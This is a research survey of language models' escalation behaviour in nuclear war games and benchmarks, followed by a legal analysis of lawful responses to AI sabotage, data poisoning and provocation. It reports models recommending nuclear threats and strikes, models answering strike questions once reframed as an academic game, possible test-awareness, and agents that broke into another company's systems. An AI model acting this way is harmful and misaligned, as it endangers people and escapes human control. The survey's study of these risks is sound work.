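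The median of 900 is halfway between the values for two actions, threatening major cities (850) and giving a final nuclear warning (950). Both are threats, although they have higher values than a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725). Two of the eight peaks reached 1,000 only through simulated accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. If those choices replace the accidents, Payne's figures give a median of about 790, which is still a very large change from the open-ended games.

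The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
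| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models made nuclear threats in every game, but strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. How often models went beyond threats to limited nuclear use is less clear. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but he counts every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are only threats (850 and 950). Actual use may therefore have been somewhat less common.

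The threats usually failed. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing.

The rules partly explain this behaviour. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In games with a deadline, whoever held more territory on the last turn won, and the loser had no later turn in which to retaliate. A player that cared only about winning would have good reason to take extreme risks at the end, whereas a real leader would still face the consequences after the deadline.

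The deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, according to the briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from the scenarios'. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test. The results show that GPT-5.2's restraint could disappear under pressure, but there were too few games to estimate reliably how often it would.

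### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, also tested GPT-5.2, along with seven other models. It asked them separate multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a game. The 151 scenarios cover several areas of nuclear policy, and 76 of them are about escalation. In those, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses among options that the researchers group into three tiers: no escalation, conventional (threatening or using conventional force) and nuclear (threatening or using nuclear force).

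The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all areas. In the escalation scenarios, the share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

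The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model will recommend. Even five runs can miss a nuclear choice, because a model with a 20 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear option in each run has about a 33 per cent chance of choosing none in five runs.

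Models also chose nuclear options considerably more often for some states than for others, on average in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear choices for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

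Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not whether either model does so more often than a human adviser would.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could make a model less escalatory. They reused the neutral starting scenario of Rivera and colleagues and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries. In some versions they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In others they changed the instructions, for example by telling the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted. They ran each version ten times.

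| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | — |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear actions disappeared when the model had to think about de-escalation. However, the original average of 0.08 per country amounts to only about six actions across all ten simulations, so this is weak evidence that the instruction prevents them. Some escalation remained in every version. The study didn't measure how well the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have received an excellent score.

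Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in one scenario, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They do show that a study using only the default settings may exaggerate how much a carefully configured system would escalate.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

Payne found that a seemingly restrained model could become extremely aggressive. Elbaum and Panter found much calmer behaviour was possible from a model that had escalated. These findings are compatible because both concern how a model's behaviour changes with its instructions and situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports both effects in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and a prompt that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation.

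A government can choose an AI adviser's instructions and temperature, but an enemy may still impose a deadline or threaten the state's survival. Elbaum and Panter tested the instruction to think about de-escalation in a neutral scenario, and Payne didn't vary such instructions, so neither study shows whether the instruction still works on the last turn of a game like Payne's.

### Predicting what an AI adviser would recommend

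Researchers can use these simulations to predict how an AI adviser would behave, or to predict how human leaders would respond to a provocation. The first use is much easier to justify because the simulation tests the adviser itself, or something close to it.

A model's sensitivity to prompts in a war game matters because a model advising a real government may be just as sensitive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A ministry that tested its AI adviser only in English, or only with direct questions, could misjudge how it would behave.

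Training on fiction and strategy texts is also less of a problem for this use. If Cold War writings about limited nuclear war make a model too ready to recommend a strike in a game, it will have the same tendency when it advises the ministry. The lack of real stakes matters less than it does for human players, because an AI adviser has nothing personal to lose in a real war either. It may still behave differently if it can tell a test from a real crisis, so the test should resemble its actual work as closely as possible.

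Little public record exists of how AI advisers have behaved in real crises, but a government can build its own record by saving their recommendations from exercises and daily use. The government would have to test the complete system, including instructions, documents and tools, and repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model. Rare failures would still be hard to exclude, because by the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a nuclear recommendation would be compatible with a rate as high as one in 1,000.

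Leaders may reject an AI adviser's recommendations, so even predicting those recommendations accurately would not be enough to estimate the risk of escalation. To estimate how much the adviser adds to that risk, researchers would need to give the same crisis to human teams with and without the adviser and compare their decisions.

### Predicting how human leaders would respond

Using a model to predict human leaders requires evidence that it responds as they would, and there is very little such evidence. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulated crisis, and the human players fell in the middle of the range. These results show some resemblance, but a model can match the average person and still fail to predict what a particular government would do. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated pacifists and sociopaths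 made the same choices, which suggests that models may fail in this way.

Sensitivity to prompts is a serious defect in a forecast of human behaviour. If a model predicts retaliation when asked in English and restraint when asked the same question in Japanese, at least one prediction is misleading. Averaging the two doesn't help unless there is reason to think the errors cancel out.

A model's training texts may also contain more about what strategists and novelists imagined than about what leaders did. Payne suggests that Cold War writings that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable may help explain his results. Testing a model on famous crises wouldn't show whether it can predict behaviour in new ones, because its training texts probably include how the famous ones ended. It might correctly predict Soviet behaviour in the Cuban Missile Crisis from those texts but be unable to predict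 how China would respond to a sabotaged training run.

The lack of real stakes matters much more here. Payne notes that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a language model may write about such fear without being restrained by it. The problem is older than language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, when the American military tried replacing human players with computer models in earlier war games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. Human players don't face real stakes either, and Lin-Greenberg warns that they may take more risks than they would in a crisis. But the strategist Thomas Schelling, who planned many government war games, thought players found it hard not to start treating a scenario as real.

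Payne's models forecast each other fairly well on average, but they could still make a disastrous error. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action about two-thirds of the time. In one game, however, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and expected GPT-5.2 to stop at a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Predicting a president is also a different task from predicting another language model.

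A convincing test would start with new human games whose results the model could not have read. Researchers would change one fact, as in the drone games, and record the model's forecasts before any human team played. Suppose the model predicted that 70 per cent of teams would retaliate if sabotage killed technicians, and 20 per cent if it only destroyed an AI system. The human results would have to come close to both figures. The model would need to repeat this across many games and different wordings, and predict more accurately than base rates and expert panels.

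That would justify using the model to predict human players, but not yet human leaders. Lin-Greenberg's players were military planners, while the decision to retaliate usually belongs to politicians, who may worry more about public opinion. To justify predicting leaders, researchers would also have to record the model's forecasts for many real crises that began after its training ended, and show that they were more accurate than the alternatives. For retaliation over AI sabotage, such a record may never exist, so trust in the model would have to rest on its accuracy in the closest available cases, such as cyberattacks and the loss of drones. None of the studies described here comes near that standard. Their simulated responses can suggest possibilities a planner has overlooked, but the percentage of simulations that end in retaliation should not be treated as the probability that a real government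 would retaliate.

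## Which responses international law allows

International law restricts how a state may respond to a provocation. The rules on force come mainly from the United Nations Charter and from customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them binding. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) interprets both. The UN General Assembly said in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), volume 107 of the US Naval War College's journal *International Law Studies*, examines what this might mean.

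### When a state may respond with force

Judging whether a forcible response is lawful starts with the act that provoked it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. Missile strikes count as force, and so does a cyberattack that makes aircraft crash. Governments disagree about cyberattacks that only delete data or stop computers from working. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states would count these as force if their effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others might also include digital sabotage that does widespread economic damage. Buchan thinks this goes too far, because he sees the purpose of Article 2(4) as preventing violence.

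Even if the act was a use of force, it may not have been grave enough to justify force in return. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. A minor clash or cyberattack can therefore break Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. But International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that the United States agrees with Australia, Estonia and France on judging whether a cyber operation is force mainly by its consequences.

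The right to use force also depends on timing. A state may use force to stop an attack that is under way. If the attack has ended but belongs to a series, the victim may act to prevent the next one. If no more attacks are likely, an armed response is an unlawful reprisal unless it follows within a reasonable time, according to *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026). An armed response meant only to punish the attacker is not self-defence.

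Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before an attack has begun. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers still use this formula to define an imminent attack. Others say that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an attack to have started.

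Those who accept anticipatory self-defence also disagree about what "imminent" means. Roscini would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything but force. Under a standard quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, a state needs only "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Some lawyers would let a state act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is further off in time. Roscini finds no basis in the Charter or in general state practice for preventive force against an attack that is merely possible.

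A state under attack must still show that force is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if peaceful means, such as negotiation, sanctions or blocking the attacker's access to a network, could not reasonably be expected to stop the attack. The state doesn't have to try these means first if they would clearly fail. It must report its actions to the UN Security Council immediately, and its right to use force lapses while the Council is taking effective measures.

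Most scholars judge proportionality by what it takes to end the attack, rather than by comparing the damage on each side. If one AI system is guiding a swarm of attacking drones, destroying the system may be proportionate even if it is worth more than everything the drones have hit. Bombing its developer's other offices after the swarm is grounded would be disproportionate. The scale of a response can still be evidence that it went beyond defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ found an American operation against Iran disproportionate. The operation had destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody.

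### Retorsion and countermeasures

Most retaliation over AI involves no force. A state may always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as refusing visas or leaving talks. It doesn't have to show that the other state did anything wrong.

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is excused because it responds to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law.

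| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 22 | A lawful countermeasure excuses a breach of duty towards the state that committed the earlier wrong |
| 49 | The aim must be to make that state stop and repair the wrong; the effects should be reversible as far as possible |
| 50 | Countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or harm diplomats |
| 51 | They must be commensurate with the injury |
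| 52 | The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights; it must normally stop if the wrong has ended and a court with power to bind both sides has the case |
| 53 | They must end once the other state has complied |
| 54 | The Articles leave open what states other than the injured one may do |

Suppose two states have agreed by treaty to inspect each other's data centres, and the first locks out the second's inspectors. After demanding access and offering to talk, the second state could shut out the first's inspectors until its own were readmitted. The breach would not justify bombing the data centre. If the first state had a right to exclude the inspectors, the second would itself be breaking the treaty by responding this way.

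Governments often use the word "countermeasures" for responses that don't need this excuse. China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" in November 2026 over the new American chip rule. If China had responded by restoring its ban on selling gallium to American buyers, that might have been retorsion, since general international law doesn't oblige a country to sell its minerals. In that case, China wouldn't have had to prove that the chip rule was unlawful.

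The legal category of a response depends on the duties the two states owe each other, whatever a ministry calls it. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans, with an exception for essential security whose limits are contested. If a ban broke those rules and the exception didn't apply, China would need a legal justification, and WTO members have agreed to take their trade disputes through the organisation's own procedures.

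### When an AI system causes harm by mistake

Suppose a state sends an AI-guided drone to kill a terrorist in a neighbouring country, and the drone mistakenly kills a civilian in a third country. Most scholars who have considered such mistakes think that a state breaks Article 2(4) of the UN Charter only if it intends to use force against the state it hits. On that view, the strike on the third country would be an accident and would not break the article. Buchan thinks that intention is not required.

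Both sides cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which happened because of an outdated map. Supporters of the intention requirement note that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the prohibition on force. Buchan replies that China said the bombing violated international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called it a breach of the UN Charter.

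Recent statements about cyber operations support him better. Australia and New Zealand look at a cyber operation's "intended or reasonably expected" effects, and the African Union refers to "expected" ones. Buchan also notes that no government's statement so far makes intention a condition. However, the United States has listed intent as one factor to consider, and governments that don't mention it may not have thought about it.

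Buchan would replace intention with a test of causation. The harm must be foreseeable to a reasonable state and must not have happened without the state's act. Under this test, a state whose surveillance drone crashes on a village in a storm has used force if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak event. Likewise, if a hacker takes control of the drone, the state is responsible if it should have known that the drone was easy to hack. A state that releases an AI system without testing it enough to predict its behaviour would be responsible for almost any damage the system does.

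One of Buchan's examples is spying software that decides by itself to delete data or shut down networks, which he thought was beyond current technology. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government would find it harder to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. Article 2(4) did not apply to that case, because it binds states and a company had deployed the agents.

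Katie Johnston argues in the same International Law Studies volume that AI does not change the threshold for an armed attack, because the threshold depends on the scale and effects of the force, and AI is only a means of deciding to use it. A missile salvo is equally grave whether a program or a general launches it, and whether or not either made a mistake. She accepts that AI, like any new weapons technology, requires some thought about what counts as an imminent attack.

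If Johnston is right, an AI accident could be grave enough to count as an armed attack, but the victim would still have to show that force was necessary. If the state responsible promptly admits the accident, shuts the system down and provides records, the attack is over and force is no longer needed to stop it. A working incident channel between China and the United States could therefore affect whether the law permits force, as well as calm the two governments.

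### Using AI to decide on self-defence

Roscini asks whether AI could help governments judge if force is necessary and proportionate. A system might forecast whether sanctions would stop an attack, or estimate how many civilians a planned strike would kill. He expects the standard of care to rise as such tools become available, because governments will have more information before they act.

Roscini doubts that software can judge whether an alternative is reasonable or whether harm is excessive, because both judgements depend on context and on weighing different values. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances, so there is little data to learn from. An enemy could also feed a system false data to make an attack seem to come from somewhere else. The ICJ treats necessity as a "strict and objective" requirement, so a government could not justify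 a strike by citing its system's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of attack. At a minimum, he says, the system would have to give the grounds for its estimate.

Grimal and Pollard go further in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), arguing that AI should be able to authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent. Suppose a system predicts in 2021 that a rival will attack in 2029. Under the usual rule, the state would have to show that force was already the last resort in 2021, which is almost impossible. Under their proposal, the system would calculate every move and countermove, as a chess program does, to determine whether force would be the last resort in 2029. The state could then act early if that would cause less harm. The system would also have to confirm that the threat was real, choose a military target, keep civilian harm within legal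 limits and consider how the country would recover afterwards. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that current law generally does not permit this.

Roscini objects that chess has two players and a fixed set of moves, while world politics has endless variables, so the prediction is still only a probability. Even a certain prediction would not be enough to justify a strike, because eight years leave ample time for negotiation and sanctions. This second objection is harder to answer, since better forecasting doesn't remove it and may even give diplomats more time. Grimal and Pollard expect people to trust AI predictions once the systems have a good record. But a state that strikes first never learns whether the attack would have come, so its strikes would add nothing to that record.

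### Could building superintelligence justify force?

The claim that a state may attack a superintelligence project in self-defence also depends on loosening the requirement that an armed attack be imminent. A draft treaty published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this claim in Article XII, on "protective actions". The article describes superintelligence developed anywhere as a threat to every party. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

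Under this provision, a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it by cyber operation, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force, even in a country outside the treaty. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons for acting and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. Other parties would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate for it. The treaty's executive council would review the action.

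The argument for reading self-defence this way is that the usual rule might leave a state defenceless. If a superintelligence could disable a country's forces within minutes, the country might have no time to act once an attack became imminent. Its last chance to defend itself might be before its rival finished the system. Supporters could add that the ICJ, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, declined to rule out even their use when a state's very survival is at stake.

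That opinion concerns the means a state may use in self-defence, and it doesn't remove the need for an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the fact that a model might become dangerous next year does not make an attack imminent. The draft provision would allow action against a state that "imminently intends" to conduct forbidden research, but the law on anticipatory self-defence requires the attack itself to be imminent. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen write in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States.

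Arguments about who attacks and with what intention don't show that a feared future attack is imminent. On intention, supporters might reply that the main danger is a loss of control, which needs no hostile intention, and Buchan and Johnston would agree that force can be accidental. On who attacks, Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, gives them some support when a company is building the system, because he treats an armed attack as a factual occurrence and criticises rules that leave states unable to defend themselves against non-state groups abroad.

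The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States had no right of self-defence when it struck Iran in 2026, because Iran was negotiating and was not attacking the United States or Israel. It also cites American testimony from March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States used force anyway, so a weak legal case may not stop a government that fears a rival's AI either.

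The draft treaty could change what is lawful between its parties, since a state can consent to the use of force on its territory. It is doubtful whether consent given years earlier would still count once the government objected. The treaty could not bind countries that did not join it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack, but China and the United States could each veto action against their own projects.

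A state would have a stronger case for self-defence if it had evidence that its rival had a working AI system and had ordered it to disable the state's missiles that night. Without such evidence, current law gives little support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is self-defence, at least if the sabotage involves force.

### Sabotage below the level of force

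Some sabotage may not need to be justified as self-defence, because it may not count as a use of force. Corn and Jensen think this is probably true of data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong things. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen found no state that had called it one.

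A saboteur must also respect the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, the saboteur's intended outcome matters more than the corruption of the data. Poisoning Chinese data might be coercion if the United States did it to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right. The source of the data and its value to AI development also matter. Corn and Jensen conclude that a carefully designed operation might not break any international rule, but they stress that they are not recommending one.

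Their conclusion is plausible for a small operation that slows a project down. It is weaker for one that ruins a frontier training run worth billions of dollars, because Buchan argues that corrupting data or disabling computers can count as force if the effects are serious enough. If people later died because a hospital relied on the faulty model, the saboteur could also be responsible for those deaths, provided it should have foreseen them. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without coercing it. France says it can, while Britain denies that there is a separate rule on sovereignty. If the law allows the United States to poison Chinese data, it also allows China to do the same to the United States.

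### Responses in four of the test cases

The table assumes that the sanctions break no trade agreement.

| Case | Lawful | Disputed | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large cluster | Protests, an end to chip sales, a cluster of one's own | Data poisoning that causes no physical damage | Bombing the cluster |
| The covertly sabotaged run | Public accusation, sanctions, a demand for compensation | Disabling the saboteur's servers | A missile strike in revenge |
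| The copied model | Sanctions on the company | Countermeasures against its home state | Any use of force |
| The hosted targeting system | Asking the host country to stop the military use; sanctions if it refuses | A strike if the host refuses | A strike when peaceful means would work |

The state with the large cluster has not broken any legal duty, so its rival has no breach that would justify countermeasures. If a treaty limited cluster size, exceeding the limit would be a breach, but it would still not be an armed attack.

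The damage from covert sabotage probably falls short of an armed attack under the Nicaragua judgment. Under the American view, the sabotage could still justify self-defence if it counts as force at all. But the victim traces it only later, when force is no longer needed for defence unless more attacks are likely.

The victim may take countermeasures if the sabotage broke a rule such as non-intervention. After demanding compensation, it could temporarily disable the saboteur's servers to obtain it. Ruining the saboteur's model would be hard to defend because the damage can't be reversed. If Corn and Jensen are right and the sabotage broke no rule, the victim has no right to countermeasures, but it could carry out the same kind of sabotage in return because that would be just as lawful.

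The company that copied the model broke a contract with another company, but that does not mean its home state broke international law. The victim's government can sanction the company without proving that the state did. To take countermeasures against the state, it would have to show that the state directed or controlled the copying, or broke a duty of its own, such as a treaty obligation to protect trade secrets. The American agencies' claim that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy would not be enough, because a government can encourage an industry without directing what each company does. The victim company cannot take countermeasures because only states have that right.

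The hosted targeting system is the hardest case because its servers are in a neutral country. If the army using it is carrying out an unlawful armed attack, the victim state may defend itself. Roscini notes that self-defence can extend to a neutral country's territory only if that is necessary and proportionate to stop the attack. The victim state should therefore normally ask the host country to cut off the army's access before considering a strike. If the host refuses and the system is directing attacks, a strike might be lawful, though the host would probably dispute that. Any strike would also have to comply with the separate rules on military targets and civilian harm.

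Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates raise the same problem. The Center for International Policy argues that the United States acted unlawfully when it attacked Iran with Israel. If the attack was unlawful, Iran had a right to defend itself, but it would still have to show that it needed to hit the data centres to stop the attack. That is hard to show without proof that they had a military use.

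## Whether the law forbids provoking a response

In the remaining test case, a state stages a lawful show of AI capability in the hope that a rival will attack it. If the rival does, its attack is unlawful. The first state's legal position depends on two separate questions: whether the show was itself unlawful, and whether a state that invites an attack loses its right to defend itself.

### No general rule against provocation

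International law has no general rule against provoking another state. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. A state may therefore build weapons that frighten its neighbours, and the same reasoning applies to a giant AI cluster. However, several rules prohibit particular kinds of provocation.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice treated a threat as unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A state that demonstrates an AI system capable of disabling missiles has not necessarily threatened anyone. It makes an unlawful threat if it adds that it will use the system unless its rival gives up an island. It may lawfully warn that it will use the system to stop an armed attack.

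The rule of non-intervention prohibits provocations that amount to coercion. Building a better AI model puts pressure on a rival but doesn't usually dictate the rival's choices. The Lieber Institute analysis concludes that China's AI research is not, in most cases, a prohibited intervention against the United States, even though the US government regards it as a serious strategic challenge.

States must also settle their disputes peacefully, but this duty doesn't forbid them to start one. Under the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, states are to refrain from action that may aggravate a dispute enough to endanger peace. That is probably the closest international law comes to a ban on provocation. But the declaration isn't a treaty, and it gives no test for which otherwise lawful acts go too far. In a particular case, the Security Council can, unless a permanent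 member uses its veto, find a threat to peace and order a state to stop even if the state has broken no rule.

States can also ban specific provocations by treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's passing ships. A captain can easily tell whether he is breaking that rule. The United States and China have published no comparable list of banned provocations involving AI.

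### No self-defence against lawful self-defence

A state that makes an armed attack can't claim self-defence when its victim lawfully fights back. The United States Military Tribunals at Nuremberg applied this rule in April 1949 in their *Judgment in Ministries Case*, which concerned senior German officials. The judges held that a state that starts an aggressive war loses the right of self-defence against those enforcing the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war. They took from criminal law the principle that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense".

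Some defendants argued that Germany had been provoked. They said the victors had imposed the harsh Versailles Treaty by force, so Germany had to use force to escape it. The judges did not decide whether the treaty was unjust, because they thought this made no difference. Germany had since freely promised to respect the countries it later attacked. Even without those promises, the judges thought, a time must come when a state can no longer use aggression to correct an old wrong. They also held that the Soviet Union's part in the invasion of Poland could not reduce the defendants' guilt.

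The Nuremberg rule applies to attackers, not to everyone who provokes an attack, so the saboteur's rights depend largely on how serious the first act was. Suppose a state secretly ruins a rival's training run, and the rival retaliates with missiles. If the sabotage was too minor to be an armed attack, the missile strike is unlawful and the saboteur may defend itself. Under the broader American view of self-defence, the strike might be lawful if the sabotage counted as force and the missiles were necessary to stop more of it. The saboteur would then have no right to resist.

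### When a provoker comes under unlawful attack

A state that provokes an attack, but has not itself attacked, keeps the law's protection. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression*, adopted in 1974 as Resolution 3314, provides in Article 5 that "no consideration of whatever nature" can justify aggression. An insult, an export ban or an alarming data centre therefore cannot justify an invasion. Article 5 doesn't limit self-defence, because lawfully resisting an armed attack is not aggression.

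Provocation might still affect whether the Security Council calls an act aggression. Under Article 2 of the General Assembly's resolution, using armed force first, in breach of the Charter, is initial evidence of aggression, but the Council may decide otherwise based on other circumstances. Such a decision wouldn't make the force lawful. According to the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, a background note on the resolution, the Council has rarely if ever used the definition to decide whether an act is aggression. Article 5 is persuasive mainly because it follows from the Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation.

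It is less obvious that a state should keep its right of self-defence if it wanted to be attacked. Green argues in *Self-Defence* that a state's motives do not affect whether its defence is lawful. The tests are whether it suffered an armed attack and whether its response was necessary and proportionate. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that an additional motive could not deprive the United States of its right to collective self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, several judges thought the American strikes on Iran were partly punitive, but the majority judgment applied only the usual tests. Governments often separate motive from legality too. In 1958 the Soviet Union accused the United States of intervening in Lebanon for oil, but based its legal objection on the absence of an armed attack.

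The international lawyer Derek Bowett took the opposite view, that self-defence requires good faith. He inferred this from the main Nuremberg tribunal's remark that Germany did not plan its invasion of Norway to forestall an imminent Allied landing. Green's account better fits how courts and governments have applied the law since. However, his examples mostly concern a state's motives for fighting back, and a baiting state also had a motive for its earlier act. If a bad motive for the response doesn't remove the right to self-defence, a bad motive for a lawful display probably doesn't either, but the ICJ has not decided such a case.

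The tests of necessity and proportionality still limit how the baiting state can respond. If the rival fires one missile at an empty building and then stops, a long bombing campaign prepared in advance would fail both.

### Years of provocation before the Georgia war

Georgia and Russia both blamed their 2008 war on provocation. The European Union commissioned an inquiry, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, which reported in September 2009. It found that open hostilities began on the night of 7 August 2008, when Georgia shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. It also described the shelling as the culmination of a long period of tension, provocations and incidents.

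Some of the earlier acts were unlawful in themselves. Russia had given citizenship to large numbers of people in Georgia's breakaway regions, which the inquiry considered a breach of international law and an interference in Georgia's affairs. Even so, these acts did not give Georgia a right to shell the town. Georgia said it was responding to a Russian invasion, but the inquiry could not substantiate a large-scale Russian incursion before the shelling.

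The inquiry then found that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers in South Ossetia at first, but that its later advance deep into Georgia went far beyond reasonable defence. It concluded that, to the extent this advance was unlawful, Georgian forces resisting it were acting in self-defence, even though Georgia had used unlawful force at the beginning.

This method keeps the history of provocation separate from the legality of each use of force. The inquiry refused to assign overall responsibility for the conflict to one side, but it still decided which attacks were unlawful. A similar inquiry into an AI conflict could find that years of intrusions and chip bans explained an attack on a data centre without justifying it.

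### Defences that a state can lose through its own conduct

Under the 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States, a state's role in causing the situation it faces matters, but mostly for defences other than self-defence. Each article in the table excuses a state for breaking a duty.

| Article | Defence | When the state's own conduct excludes it | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Force majeure: an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to perform the duty | The situation is due to the state's conduct, alone or combined with other factors, or the state accepted the risk | A duty that has only become harder to perform |
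| 24 | Distress: an official has no other reasonable way to save their own life or lives in their care | The situation is due to the state's conduct, alone or combined with other factors | Threats to property, or an act likely to create an equal or greater danger |
| 25 | Necessity: breaking the duty is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril | The state has contributed to the situation | Serious harm to another state's essential interests, or force that the Charter prohibits |

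A state can lose a force majeure defence if the situation is "due to" its own conduct, and a necessity defence if it "contributed" to the situation. In its official commentary, the International Law Commission explains that a state doesn't lose force majeure just because it unwittingly contributed in good faith, but only if its role was substantial. The wording on necessity is stricter, though a merely incidental contribution doesn't count there either. Hungary lost a necessity argument before the ICJ in 1997, after it abandoned a dam project on the Danube, partly because it had helped bring about the situation it complained of.

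Suppose a state sabotages a rival's training run, and the rival's hackers retaliate against the state's power grid. The state then stops sending a neighbour the electricity it owes under a treaty, to keep its own hospitals running. It probably can't plead necessity, because its sabotage helped to cause the shortage. If the attack made it physically impossible to send any electricity, the state could try pleading force majeure instead. A court would then have to decide whether the blackout was "due to" the sabotage even though the rival freely chose to retaliate, and the commentary is unclear on this point.

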